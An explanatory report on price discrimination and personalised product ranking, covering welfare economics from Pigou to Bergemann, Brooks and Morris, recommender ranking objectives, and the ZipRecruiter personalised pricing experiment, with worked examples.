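# Price discrimination in retail and unequal treatment by AI recommendation systems

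## Prices set for a person and products chosen for a person

Ruth and Daniel each want a kettle. A hypothetical online shop, Alder, offers the same steel kettle to Ruth for $30 and to Daniel for $36. Another shop, Birch, charges everyone the same price for each kettle, but Ruth's search results start with a plain one at $20 and Daniel's start with a temperature-controlled one at $50. Daniel could also buy the plain kettle for $20, but he would have to scroll down to find it.

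Alder sets a price for the person, as sellers have long done. People still haggle over cars, and cinemas sell cheaper tickets to students. Spivack (2026), in *The Price is Right*, a report for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, calls the uniform price a relatively modern idea, purportedly introduced by American Quakers in the mid-to-late 1800s. Birch chooses products for the person with a much newer tool, a recommendation system, which is software that learns from data which products to show someone and in what order. Examples include the system behind the row of suggestions on a retailer's home page and an AI assistant that shops for its user.

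The long record on unequal prices may not help determine whether such a system can unintentionally leave some groups of consumers worse off. That record deals mostly with differences in what people pay for the same item, and there are no such differences to measure at Birch.

### What the buyer gains and what the seller earns

Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would pay for a product. The textbook CORE Econ treats it as an indicator of how much the person values the product. If Ruth would buy a steel kettle at $40 but not at $41, her willingness to pay is $40.

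Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price paid, and zero for a person who does not buy. The economist Alfred Marshall named it in *Principles of Economics*, which Econlib reproduces, and used tea as an example. A person might be willing to pay 10 shillings for a single pound of tea a year rather than go without. If shops sell it at 2 shillings, the surplus on that pound is 8 shillings. Ruth's surplus on the steel kettle is $10 at a price of $30 and $4 at $36.

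Cost affects what the seller earns, and it also distinguishes price discrimination from ordinary pricing. Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing when the cost of serving them does not explain the difference. If Daniel lived on an island and the courier charged $6 more to reach him, his $36 price would not be price discrimination. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) excludes insurance and credit for the same reason, since a riskier customer costs more to serve. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because an insurer's estimate of a customer's cost is itself a prediction from data about that customer.

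Price sensitivity is how sharply a person's chance of buying falls as the price rises. Suppose the steel kettle costs Alder $18. Of 100 visitors who resemble Ruth, 20 buy at $30 and 10 at $36. Of 100 who resemble Daniel, 20 buy at $30 and 17 at $36. Alder sets two prices solely because raising the price to $36 cuts its profit on the visitors like Ruth from $240 to $180 but lifts its profit on the visitors like Daniel from $240 to $306.

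None of this requires Daniel to be rich. A poor person with no other shop within reach, or anyone in a hurry, may be quite insensitive to price. In the US Federal Trade Commission's research summaries (2025) on pricing from personal data, staff describe a hypothetical parent who picks fast delivery for infant formula. A retailer could infer from that choice that the parent is rushed and will not quibble over the price.

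### How a system learns what to show

A learned personalisation system starts from a record of behaviour. Amazon (2026) says it profiles customers using their orders, the pages they view, their searches and returns, what they watch on Prime Video or read on Kindle, and account details such as their postal address. It says it uses no third-party data to build these profiles and keeps them for at most 13 months. FTC staff say some tools on the market track more detailed behaviour, such as mouse movements and periods when the browser is idle.

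The next step is to predict whether a person will click on or buy a product. The data come from a log that records, each time the shop displays a product, the person, the product, the price, and whether the person clicked or bought. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe such a log in *PEETS*. It comes from Fliggy, the travel site of the Chinese group Alibaba, where the system suggests extras such as flight protection to people buying a plane ticket. The training data contained 11 million displays, 3.3 million clicks and 1 million purchases.

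Training adjusts a neural network until its predicted probabilities fit those rows. The measure of misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened, averaged over the rows. If nobody clicked, a prediction of 0.9 for a click adds about 2.3 to the total and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 0.1, so confident mistakes add much more. The trained network then predicts the chance of a click, and the chance of a purchase after a click, for any new pairing of person and product. If the log contains a pattern of owners of expensive laptops liking expensive kettles, and the pattern improves the fit, training will tend to pick it up without an engineer writing a rule for it.

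The shop still has to turn predictions into a page, and here somebody does make a choice, namely the target. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 papers on industrial systems. They describe shops as pursuing clicks, the share of visitors who buy, or the total value of goods sold, and they note that a system which recommends only appealing, cheap things will hurt the last of these. At Fliggy the expected sales value of showing a product is

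score = P(click) × P(purchase after a click) × price.

For the live ranking, Huang and colleagues replace the price with its logarithm, raised to a power that the operator sets. If the power is zero, price has no effect on the ranking. Shopee, a large marketplace in Southeast Asia and Latin America, multiplies the same three quantities, then adds a term for advertising revenue and another for relevance to the search. *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company tunes the three weights to balance user experience against business objectives, and that one request can involve up to 4,096 candidate products.

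*Ranking Policy Learning via Marketplace Expected Value Estimation From Observational Data* (2024) makes a search engine's reward for a sale proportional to the price if the goal is revenue, and the same for every sale if the goal is volume. Heng (2026), in *StoBasket*, objects that retailers depend on contribution margin, the price minus the variable cost of the product, and proposes ranking offers by the margin they are likely to add. If a shopper swaps regular burger patties (margin $1.50) for premium ones (margin $3.00), the shop gains $1.50, because it loses the margin on the regular ones.

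Birch is the clearest example of how much depends on the target. Suppose the plain kettle costs the shop $15 and the temperature-controlled one $30, and the system predicts the following.

| Shopper | Kettle | Chance of purchase | Expected revenue | Expected margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Plain, $20 | 10% | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Ruth | Temperature-controlled, $50 | 3% | $1.50 | $0.60 |
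| Daniel | Plain, $20 | 10% | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Daniel | Temperature-controlled, $50 | 6% | $3.00 | $1.20 |

With the same predictions, a ranking by chance of purchase puts the plain kettle first for both shoppers, and a ranking by margin puts the $50 kettle first for both. Only a ranking by revenue puts the plain kettle first for Ruth and the $50 kettle first for Daniel.

A shop cannot push expensive products without limit, because people ignore bad suggestions. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated recommender that picks the most profitable items from those a user is predicted to like. If items need a predicted rating above 4.9, too few qualify for the recommender to find profitable ones. If they only need a rating above 3.0, users reject too many of the suggestions. Profit is highest when the minimum is 4.5, which still keeps recommendations fairly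 close to what users want.

None of these targets is consumer surplus, though, so fairly close may still not be best for the buyer. If Daniel buys the $50 kettle, the log shows that it was worth at least $50 to him, but not how much more. Suppose he would have paid up to $55 for it and up to $32 for the plain one. The expensive kettle then leaves him $5 of surplus where the plain one would have left $12, so he is $7 worse off for having bought the first product on the page. If he would have paid $80 for the expensive kettle, it was the better choice for him. The log records the same sale in both cases. Returns and repeat visits may indicate which case it was, and a system could learn from them if its target gave them any weight.

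Personalised pricing uses nearly the same methods as personalised recommendation. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, divides it into collecting data, estimating willingness to pay and setting the price. The seller sees only whether each visitor bought at the price offered, so it has to estimate willingness to pay from many such outcomes, using a statistical model of choice. Birch's system makes no such estimate, but its figures of 6% for Daniel and 3% for Ruth on the $50 kettle contain much of the same information. Birch uses that information to decide what each visitor's page shows, whereas Alder would use it to change the price.

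### Four practices that the press runs together

News coverage tends to treat all of this as one thing. In *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, a glossary for the technology site Gizmodo, Novak (2026) presents "surveillance pricing" both as the common term for a range of dynamic pricing strategies and as identical to personalised pricing. Gonzaga complained of the same confusion in 2018. It helps to ask what would happen if two shoppers changed places at the same moment.

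In personalised pricing, which critics call "surveillance pricing", a seller uses data about an individual to set a price for that person. The listed price need not change. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* that a shop can advertise one price to everyone and email each customer a different coupon.

Under dynamic pricing, prices change with time, supply or demand, but at any given moment they are the same for everyone, so swapping one buyer for another would not change the price. A plane seat, for example, costs more as the cabin fills. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, found no agreed definition of the term in its update on *dynamic pricing* (2025) and settled on rapid, frequent price changes in response to demand. Ticketmaster sold some standing tickets for the band Oasis at one price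 and then released the rest at a much higher one. The regulator does not count this as dynamic pricing because the price did not respond to demand. A broader definition might include the sale, but it was not personalised pricing, because the price did not depend on who the buyer was.

A random price test is harder to recognise from outside. The seller shows visitors different prices at random to learn how many buy at each. Two people can see different prices at the same instant, as at Alder, but nothing about them explains the difference. In 2000 an Amazon customer deleted the cookies on his computer and saw the price of a DVD drop. It looked as if the shop was charging regular customers more. Amazon replied that it had been testing prices at random, and paid refunds. One shopper's comparison cannot show whether prices are random or personalised, and more recent price tests by the grocery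 service Instacart raised the same doubt. Random tests can also support personalised pricing, because they produce the record of who buys at which price that a seller needs to estimate price sensitivity.

Birch practises steering, which means showing people different products, or the same products in a different order, while keeping the price of each product the same for everyone. Gonzaga uses the term more narrowly, for showing more expensive products to people who are willing to pay more. The broad sense is more useful here because it covers any difference in what people see, whatever the reason. The best-known case is the travel site Orbitz, which showed more expensive hotels to users of Apple computers. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that there is no evidence that Apple users paid more than others for the same goods. FTC staff give a hypothetical case in which a shop's software classes a visitor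 as a new parent and fills the first page of results with higher-priced baby thermometers.

Shops can combine personalized prices with personalized product selection. A coupon that only some visitors see changes both the price and the page. FTC staff also note that a tool for ranking products could use data from a tool that sorts customers into segments.

### "Discrimination" in economics and in law

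Economists use "price discrimination" as a neutral term that covers student discounts and children's cinema tickets. In law and in most conversation, however, "discrimination" implies wrongdoing. Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore reserves "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal cases and uses "differentiation" for the neutral sense. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed Dutch consumers, they left "discrimination" out of their questions because they considered it too loaded.

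From here on, this report uses "price discrimination" in the economist's neutral sense and calls the legal wrongs disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination in some settings. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification.

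Price discrimination, in the economist's sense, can occur without discrimination in the lawyer's sense, and vice versa. Alder's $36 price for Daniel is price discrimination whatever his race or sex, and it may wrong nobody. Birch does not practise price discrimination, since each of its kettles has one price. But if its ranking led one ethnic group towards the more expensive kettles, a lawyer could still ask whether that group had been discriminated against.

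## Charging groups different prices

A cinema that sells students cheaper tickets practises third-degree price discrimination, or group pricing. It sets one price for each observable group. The name comes from Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which distinguishes three degrees. In first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most they are willing to pay. In second-degree price discrimination, the seller offers everyone the same list of prices, which vary with the quantity or version they choose.

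Under second-degree pricing, buyers sort themselves by choosing among offers open to everyone, such as buying a bulk pack or waiting for the paperback instead of buying the hardback. But a forty-year-old can't get a pensioner's discount, however little he wants to spend. Pigou thought group pricing was the only degree of price discrimination with much practical importance. Bargaining separately with every customer would cost too much and would tempt a firm's agents to take bribes, so monopolists preferred general rules and published tariffs.

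Varian (1987) notes in *Price Discrimination* that a seller can discriminate while charging everyone the same price, if some customers cost more to serve. Belgian cement sold at one delivered price throughout the country, so builders near the works helped pay for deliveries to those farther away. Varian prefers the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates if the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) differs between similar goods. This can give odd results. When Daniel's extra $6 at Alder only covers the courier to his island, he pays 1.5 times the cost of serving him ($36 against $24), while Ruth pays 1.67 times ($30 against $18). By Stigler's test, Alder is discriminating against Ruth, even though she pays less. When two groups cost the same to serve, Stigler's test gives the same answer as comparing prices.

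### What a seller needs

Varian lists three conditions for charging groups different prices. The seller needs some market power, meaning that it can charge more than marginal cost without losing all its customers. It must be able to tell the groups apart. It must also stop people who pay the low price from reselling to people who are charged the high one.

Market power also gives a seller a reason to charge different prices. If Alder charges $30 for a kettle that costs it $18, somebody who would pay at most $25 won't buy one. Cutting the price to $25 for everyone may well reduce Alder's total profit because existing customers would pay less too, but cutting it for that person alone would add $7.

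A monopolist would ideally separate all customers with a high willingness to pay from all those with a low one. Pigou thought this was unachievable, because sellers have to use groups with some "readily recognisable mark" and must not outrage the public's sense of justice. Railways, for example, wanted to charge richer passengers more but could not observe wealth, so they used visible signs of it. English and Belgian companies sold cheap workmen's tickets. Some American lines gave immigrants lower fares than native-born passengers. In certain colonies, railways charged black passengers less than white ones because they assumed black passengers were poorer. Pigou also lists London shopkeepers who charged different prices to customers with "good addresses".

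Total welfare, which is consumer surplus plus profit, also depends on where the seller draws the line between groups. Varian proves that slightly enlarging the group that pays less always raises welfare, because the seller has already put the boundary where a small move makes almost no difference to profit, and the people who cross it pay less. He calls this the Happy Hours Theorem because it implies that happy hours are always too short. It also implies that sellers define "senior citizen" too strictly.

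Services are the hardest to resell, since a customer cannot transfer a haircut to someone else. To limit the resale of goods, sellers have relied on tariffs and transport costs, contracts that forbid reselling discounted computers, and student editions of software with fewer features.

A seller that meets all three conditions maximises profit by choosing, for each group, the price p at which

p × (1 − 1/e) = c,

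where c is marginal cost and e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the product costs $10, a group with an elasticity of 3 pays $15 and a group with an elasticity of 2 pays $20. The less price-sensitive group pays more.

### A shop with ten customers

Suppose a shop sells one kind of lamp to ten people, each of whom wants at most one. The shop can tell from their postcodes which five are in group A and which five are in group B. Nobody resells the lamps and, for simplicity, they cost the shop nothing. The people in group A would pay at most $40, $60, $70, $80 and $90, and those in group B would pay at most $20, $30, $30, $40 and $50.

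The shop only needs to consider prices that equal some customer's willingness to pay, because it could raise any price in between slightly without losing a sale.

| Price | Buyers in A | Profit from A | Buyers in B | Profit from B | Profit from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 5 | $100 | 5 | $100 | $200 |
| $30 | 5 | $150 | 4 | $120 | $270 |
| $40 | 5 | $200 | 2 | $80 | $280 |
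| $50 | 4 | $200 | 1 | $50 | $250 |
| $60 | 4 | $240 | 0 | $0 | $240 |
| $70 | 3 | $210 | 0 | $0 | $210 |
| $80 | 2 | $160 | 0 | $0 | $160 |
| $90 | 1 | $90 | 0 | $0 | $90 |

If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, its best price is $40, which brings in $280 from seven sales. All five people in A buy, with surpluses of $0, $20, $30, $40 and $50, or $140 in total. In B, only the two people who would pay $40 and $50 buy, and their total surplus is $10.

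If the shop can set a price for each group, it picks the best row for each, which is $60 for A and $30 for B. Four people in each group buy, with surpluses of $0, $10, $20 and $30 in A and $0, $0, $10 and $20 in B.

| | One price of $40 | $60 for A, $30 for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 7 | 8 |
| Profit | $280 | $360 |
| Surplus of group A | $140 | $60 |
| Surplus of group B | $10 | $30 |
| Total welfare | $430 | $450 |

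Group pricing costs A $80 of surplus, gives B $20 and gives the shop $80. In A, the person who would pay $40 drops out and the other four each pay $20 more. In B, the two people who were already buying at $40 save $10 each. The two newcomers get lamps but no surplus, because they pay exactly what a lamp is worth to them. The person in B who would pay only $20 still goes without, and would get a lamp only if the shop priced person by person.

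Total welfare has risen, but consumers' combined surplus has fallen from $150 to $90. Simon Cowan, an Oxford economist, points out that competition authorities sometimes use consumer surplus as their standard instead of total welfare.

### When total welfare can rise

Because the lamps cost the seller nothing, total welfare is the sum of what they are worth to the people who get them. Under group pricing, one person who valued a lamp at $40 no longer gets one, but two people who value them at $30 each do, so total welfare rises by $20.

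When each unit costs the same to supply, group pricing can raise total welfare only if total sales rise. Suppose a store replaces a single $40 price for a lamp with group prices. People who start buying had refused at $40, so they value the lamp at less than that. Those who stop had been willing to pay $40, so the lamp is worth at least that much to them. If as many people stop as start, total welfare must fall. Varian proved this output test in very general form in 1985, building on work Richard Schmalensee published in 1981.

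Varian also puts limits on the size of the change. For the shop they are

The change in total welfare is at most 40 times the change in total sales, and at least 60 times the change in A's sales plus 30 times the change in B's sales.

If the lamps cost something, that cost is subtracted from each of the three prices. A's sales fall by one and B's rise by two, so total sales rise by one. The limits on the change in welfare are therefore $40 and $0, and the actual gain of $20 lies between them. Welfare has certainly risen when the lower limit is above zero.

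Higher sales are necessary for total value to rise but don't guarantee it, because unequal prices also send some products to people who value them less than others who go without. Eight lamps would be worth $460 in total to the eight people who value them most. Under the shop's group prices, the total is only $450, because a person in B who values a lamp at $30 has one while a person in A who values it at $40 does not. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2010), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, call this loss the misallocation effect and compare it with the output effect, the value of any additional sales. Here the output effect is $30 and the misallocation effect is minus $10.

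Pigou had already found a case in which the output effect is zero. Suppose group A has 100 people whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100, group B has 60 people spread evenly from $0 to $60, and the product again costs nothing to produce. The most profitable single price is $40, at which 60 people in A and 20 in B buy. The most profitable group prices are $50 for A and $30 for B, at which 50 people in A and 30 in B buy. Total sales are 80 either way, but under group pricing ten people in A who value the product at about $45 on average no longer buy it, and ten people in B who value it at about $35 on average now do. Total welfare is therefore $100 lower. Sales also stay the same and welfare falls whenever both demand curves are straight lines and both groups buy at the single price.

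The result is different if a single price would be too high for everyone in one group. Suppose the five people in the lamp shop's group B would pay only half as much as before ($10, $15, $15, $20 and $25). With one price, the shop would charge $60 and sell nothing to B. With group prices, it would still charge group A $60 and would sell four lamps to B at $15 each. Nobody would pay more than under the single price, and both B and the shop would gain. Varian considers this kind of example quite robust, and it is probably the best argument for letting sellers charge groups different prices.

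When both groups buy at the single price, whether charging them different prices raises total sales depends on the shape of each group's demand. Demand is convex if each further dollar cut from the price brings in more new buyers than the dollar before, and concave if each further dollar added to the price drives away more buyers than the dollar before. Joan Robinson showed in 1933 that total sales rise if the group whose price goes up has concave demand and the group whose price goes down has convex demand.

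Aguirre and colleagues test how price discrimination affects welfare by imagining a regulator who lets the gap between the two prices widen gradually from zero. While the gap is tiny, the people who lose the product value it almost as much as the people who gain it, so only the number of sales matters. As the gap widens, it matters more that the product goes to people who value it less than those who lose it. For a very large set of demand curves, total welfare either falls throughout, rises throughout, or rises and then falls. In the last case, a limited price gap would be better than no gap or an unrestricted one.

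Charging groups different prices lowers total welfare if, at the single price, demand is at least as convex in the group that will pay more as in the group that will pay less. It raises total welfare if the markup (price minus cost) multiplied by the pass-through rate is at least as large in the group with the lower price as in the other group. The pass-through rate is the amount by which the seller would raise the price if its cost rose by a dollar.

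Suppose costs are zero and one group has straight-line demand and pays $50. Its pass-through rate is one half, so its price multiplied by its pass-through rate is $25. In the other group, each extra dollar on the price loses the same percentage of the remaining buyers, so the pass-through rate is 1. If that group pays between $25 and $50, total welfare is higher than under a single price. If it pays between $50 and $100, total welfare is lower. If it pays less than $25, the test is inconclusive.

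These findings give little support to a general presumption in favour of group pricing. Aguirre and colleagues find that when each group's elasticity of demand stays the same at every price, charging two groups different prices always raises total sales but lowers total welfare if their elasticities differ by no more than one. *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) considers groups whose demand curves are shifted or stretched versions of one another. For a broad class of such curves, finer information about who belongs to which group lowers both consumer surplus and total welfare.

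### Who is in the group that pays more

The example doesn't specify who is in groups A and B, but it is natural to assume that A is richer. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, observe that the groups willing to pay more are usually those with more money, and that revenue from them can make lower prices possible for others. If A is richer, the lamp shop's group prices let two more people in the poorer group buy, and the richer group pays more.

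But suppose A is a poor district with no other shop, and B is a well-off one with a supermarket nearby. Somebody in A might pay up to $80 for a lamp because the alternative is a long bus ride, while somebody in B might stop at $30 because the supermarket sells a similar lamp for that. Every figure in the two tables stays the same, but group pricing now leaves the poor district $80 worse off and the well-off one $20 better off. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) allows for both readings in its model, where the group with the higher willingness to pay may be the rich or a disadvantaged group with worse alternatives.

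Total welfare is the same on both readings because every dollar counts equally, whoever has it. If a dollar to someone in the poor district counted 1.25 times as much as a dollar to anyone else, the $20 gain from group pricing would disappear.

A single price doesn't treat the groups neutrally either. On its own, A would face a price of $60 and B a price of $30, so at a shared price of $40, A pays less while B pays more and buys less. The single price also depends on how many people are in each group. If B had ten people instead of five, with two at each level of willingness to pay, the best single price would be $30, the same price B would get on its own. A law that made the original shop charge everyone $40 would therefore help A at B's expense, and whether that helped the poor would depend on which group they were in.

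Strack and Yang reach a similar conclusion about a more flexible rule. They consider a monopolist that knows how much each person is willing to pay but must offer each price to the same share of both groups. Both groups may gain from this rule, but it does not necessarily favour the disadvantaged group, and it may leave some of that group's members unable to buy at all.

### Chains that charge the same everywhere

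Large American retailers could charge different prices in different areas, but mostly do not. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though local incomes, competition and price sensitivity vary considerably between those stores. They estimate that the median chain would earn $16 million more profit a year if it set the most profitable price for each store. They highlight managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image among the possible explanations.

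They conclude that, compared with those store-by-store prices, uniform pricing may significantly raise what poorer households pay relative to richer ones. In these chains, poorer areas therefore seem on average more like group B than like the district with no other shop, though people in some poor areas may well have nowhere else to shop. The chains never charged the store-by-store prices, so the comparison depends on estimates of how local shoppers would respond to them.

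Even if pricing by area helped poorer households, it might not be good for consumers overall. *On Anticompetitive Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (2024) studies retail zone pricing, in which a chain sets different prices for different areas, and finds that chains with market power might use zones to increase profits by restricting total sales. By the output test, that would lower total welfare, though economies of scale or newly opened markets could reverse the effect.

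Rich and poor areas can also differ in other ways even when a chain charges the same prices everywhere. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, reexamined US store data from 2006 to 2014 and compared metropolitan areas by income. They found no clear relation between local income and the price of the same coffee at the same chain. But eggs cost 2.3 percent more for each additional $10,000 of income per person.

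The shops and products people had nearby differed much more. The poorest tenth of metropolitan areas had 2.4 chains on average and the richest tenth had 5.7. A typical chain stocked about 155 coffee products in the poorest areas and 238 in the richest. Part of that gap reflects different chains operating in different places, but even a single chain offered about 10 percent more coffee products where local income was $10,000 higher.

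## Charging each person a different price

The lamp shop would earn the most with first-degree price discrimination, charging each buyer exactly their willingness to pay. All ten people would buy, at prices from $20 to $90. The shop would earn $510, the full amount the lamps are worth to the buyers, who would have no surplus.

| | One price of $40 | $60 for A, $30 for B | A price for each person |
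| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Profit | $280 | $360 | $510 |
| Consumer surplus | $150 | $90 | $0 |
| Total welfare | $430 | $450 | $510 |

A shop that can quote $30 to one person and $90 to another doesn't have to cut everyone's price to win one more customer. It sells to everyone who values the product at more than it costs to supply, which maximizes total welfare.

But the same ability lets the shop take the whole value of each sale. The three new customers gain nothing, and the seven who used to pay $40 lose their combined surplus of $150.

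### Predicting what someone would pay

A real shop has to estimate willingness to pay from features such as location and past orders, so two people with the same features get the same price even if one wants the product far more. Dubé and Misra (2023) point out in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* that personalised pricing is therefore group pricing with very small groups. Thirty yes-or-no facts about each customer are enough to define more than a billion groups. Pigou saw that group pricing gets closer to first-degree price discrimination as the number of groups grows. Dubé and Misra doubt that sellers will ever reach it, because people switch between brands in ways that researchers can't predict even from long purchase records.

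Prediction errors leave some buyers with a surplus. Suppose the lamp shop knows only that a customer would pay either $70 or $90, with equal probability. At $90, the lamp sells half the time and brings in $45 on average, whereas at $70 it always sells. The shop therefore charges $70, so a customer who would have paid $90 keeps $20. Legal limits on the use of predictions can also leave some consumers a surplus, as Strack and Yang find for their rule against discriminating between groups.

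### The ZipRecruiter experiment

Dubé and Misra tested how close a real firm could get to charging each customer a different price. The firm was ZipRecruiter, an American website that matches job seekers with employers. Job seekers use the site free, and employers pay a monthly subscription. In 2015 the price for small employers, typically with fewer than 50 staff and one to three jobs to fill, was $99 a month. These employers had to fill in a form about the business and the job before seeing a price. Dubé and Misra used 12 of the answers, including the state, the type of company, the job category and whether the job came with medical benefits, and coded them as 133 yes-or-no features.

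For about a month from late August 2015, the site showed each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. At $99, 24 percent subscribed, compared with 18 percent at $199 and 11 percent at $399. The $399 price brought in about $44 per prospective customer, and the $99 price about $24. An extra subscriber costs the company almost nothing, so the price that brought in more revenue was also more profitable.

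Dubé and Misra's demand model gives each customer's chance of subscribing as

P(subscribe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × price))).

Here a reflects how much the customer wants the service, and b, normally negative, reflects how strongly a higher price deters them. If a is 0, the price that brings in the most revenue is $128 for a customer whose b is −0.01 and $256 for one whose b is −0.005.

Both a and b are weighted sums of the 133 features. With that many weights and fewer than 8,000 customers, an ordinary fit would pick up a lot of noise. Dubé and Misra therefore used the LASSO, a method that sets a weight to zero unless it improves the fit enough. They repeated the estimate 100 times, randomly varying how much each customer counted, and chose the prices that did best on average across the 100 versions.

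The best single price was $327, which would raise expected profit by 55 percent over the $99 price. Personalised prices would add another 19 percent, so most of the potential gain came from raising a single price that was too low. The personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. About a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so a good part of the 19 percent depends on extrapolation. ZipRecruiter's managers didn't want to charge more than $499, partly for fear of losing customers' goodwill. With that cap, personalisation would add 8 percent.

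A second experiment tested the predictions on new customers. In October and November 2015, the site quoted $99 to about a quarter of the small employers who reached the payment page, $249 to another quarter, and personalised prices of up to $499 to the rest.

| Price | Predicted revenue per prospective customer | Actual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $99 | $25.50 | $22.57 |
| $249 | $38.37 | $37.79 |
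| Personalised | $41.05 | $41.59 |

The model's personalised prices brought in 10 percent more than charging everyone $249, though the evidence for a difference is not very strong (p = 0.069). The trial did not directly test the 19 percent figure, because nobody in it saw the $327 price or any price above $499. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 and was still charging that about five years later.

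### How most customers can gain while the total falls

Replacing a uniform price of $327 with fully personalised prices would lower consumer surplus by 25 percent, from about $95 to $71 per prospective customer. Yet 63 percent of customers would see a lower price.

Charging each customer a different price can benefit most of them and still reduce their combined surplus, because the rest can lose more in total than the majority gains. Suppose ten companies each pay $327 and would subscribe at any of the prices on offer. If the price falls to $277 for six of them and rises to $477 for the other four, the six save $300 in total and the four lose $600, so their combined surplus falls by $300. ZipRecruiter would charge the highest prices to the companies that valued its service most, which also had the most surplus to lose.

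Without the $499 cap, customers would lose about $24 each on average while profit rose by less than $8, so total welfare would fall. With the cap, consumer surplus falls by only about $2 per prospective customer and profit rises by about $3, so total welfare goes up slightly.

The results also depend on which single price the personalised prices are compared with. ZipRecruiter used to charge $99, and every personalised price was higher, so no customer gained compared with the old price. The working-paper version, Dubé and Misra (2017), has slightly different estimates and puts the fall in consumer surplus from the $99 baseline at 47 percent. Dubé and Misra reasonably prefer a baseline of $327, the most profitable single price, because a maturing company would eventually have found it. However, ZipRecruiter settled on $249, and compared with that price, even capped personalised prices lower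 consumer surplus by 11 percent.

These customers were businesses. Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to gain, and larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits were the most likely to lose. Someone who cares more about small companies might welcome that. Dubé and Misra also calculated averages that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. Uncapped personalised prices raised these averages by 1 to 39 percent, depending on the size of the extra weight.

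Personalised prices in shops may not favour poorer households, some of which put up with high prices because they have no other shop nearby.

### More data can help or hurt

*Personalised Pricing* (2025) gives what is probably the usual view, that welfare generally shifts from consumers to suppliers as pricing becomes more personalised, because smaller and more uniform groups let a seller charge closer to the most each person would pay. This must be true at the limit, since first-degree discrimination leaves consumers no surplus, but not every step towards that limit need make consumers worse off.

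Dubé and Misra illustrate personalized pricing with six customers who would pay $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for something that costs almost nothing to supply.

| Groups the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4 | $12 | $3 |
| The $1 customer; everyone else | $1; $4 | $13 | $3 |
| The $1 customer; the $2 and $3 customers; the rest | $1; $2; $4 | $17 | $4 |
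| Every customer | $1 to $6 | $21 | $0 |

Once the seller can identify the customers who would pay only $2 or $3, it can cut their price to $2 without lowering it for people who would pay more. The $3 customer gains a dollar and nobody loses. If the seller then learns to tell every customer apart, it can charge each one the most they would pay, which leaves customers with no surplus.

Dubé and Misra found something similar in the ZipRecruiter data. They sorted the features into six categories and calculated prices for 62 combinations of them. Total consumer surplus was 13 to 30 percent lower under every combination than under the $327 price, but the loss didn't rise steadily as ZipRecruiter used more categories. Consumers had almost a dollar less surplus each when it could use only the benefits a job offered than when it could also use the type of company and the number of openings. But letting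 it use the state or the job category lowered their surplus.

A privacy rule that takes away some of a seller's data could therefore leave its customers worse off. In this case, though, a rule that stopped personalisation altogether would have raised their total surplus, provided the company charged everyone $327.

### Almost any division of the gains is possible

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out which combinations of profit and consumer surplus are possible when a seller without competitors charges different groups different prices. Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't be lower than at the best single price, because the seller could ignore its data and charge that price to everyone. And the two together can't exceed the total welfare from serving everyone who values the product above its cost.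 Bergemann and colleagues proved that any combination within these three limits can be produced by some way of dividing consumers into groups, with the seller charging each group the most profitable price for that group.

Suppose four of the lamp shop's customers would pay at most $20, $40, $40 and $80 for a lamp. The best single price is $40, which sells three lamps.

Suppose the shop's data put the $20 customer in a group with one of the $40 customers, and the $80 customer in a group with the other. For the first pair, a price of $20 sells two lamps and a price of $40 sells one, so either brings in $40. For the second pair, a price of $40 or $80 brings in $80. The shop earns the same whether it charges each pair its lower price or its higher one, but the customers are better off with the lower prices, because all four get a lamp instead of only two.

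| | Prices | Lamps sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One price | $40 | 3 | $120 | $40 |
| Two pairs, lower prices | $20; $40 | 4 | $120 | $60 |
| Two pairs, higher prices | $40; $80 | 2 | $120 | $0 |
| A price for each person | $20; $40; $40; $80 | 4 | $180 | $0 |

A very small change in what the customers would pay could break the ties in either direction. With many customers, mixtures of these arrangements can produce everything in between.

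The shop charges the lower prices because, in each pair, one customer would pay more than the other, but not so much more that the shop would do better selling only to that customer. If the $80 customer had been paired with the $20 customer, the shop would have charged that pair $80. An earlier draft, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), gives a general method for forming the groups. The first group contains everyone with the lowest willingness to pay, plus the same share of customers at every higher level. That share is set so that the seller earns exactly as much from the group by charging the lowest amount as by charging the original single price. Further groups are formed in the same way from the remaining customers, until the price reaches the original one.

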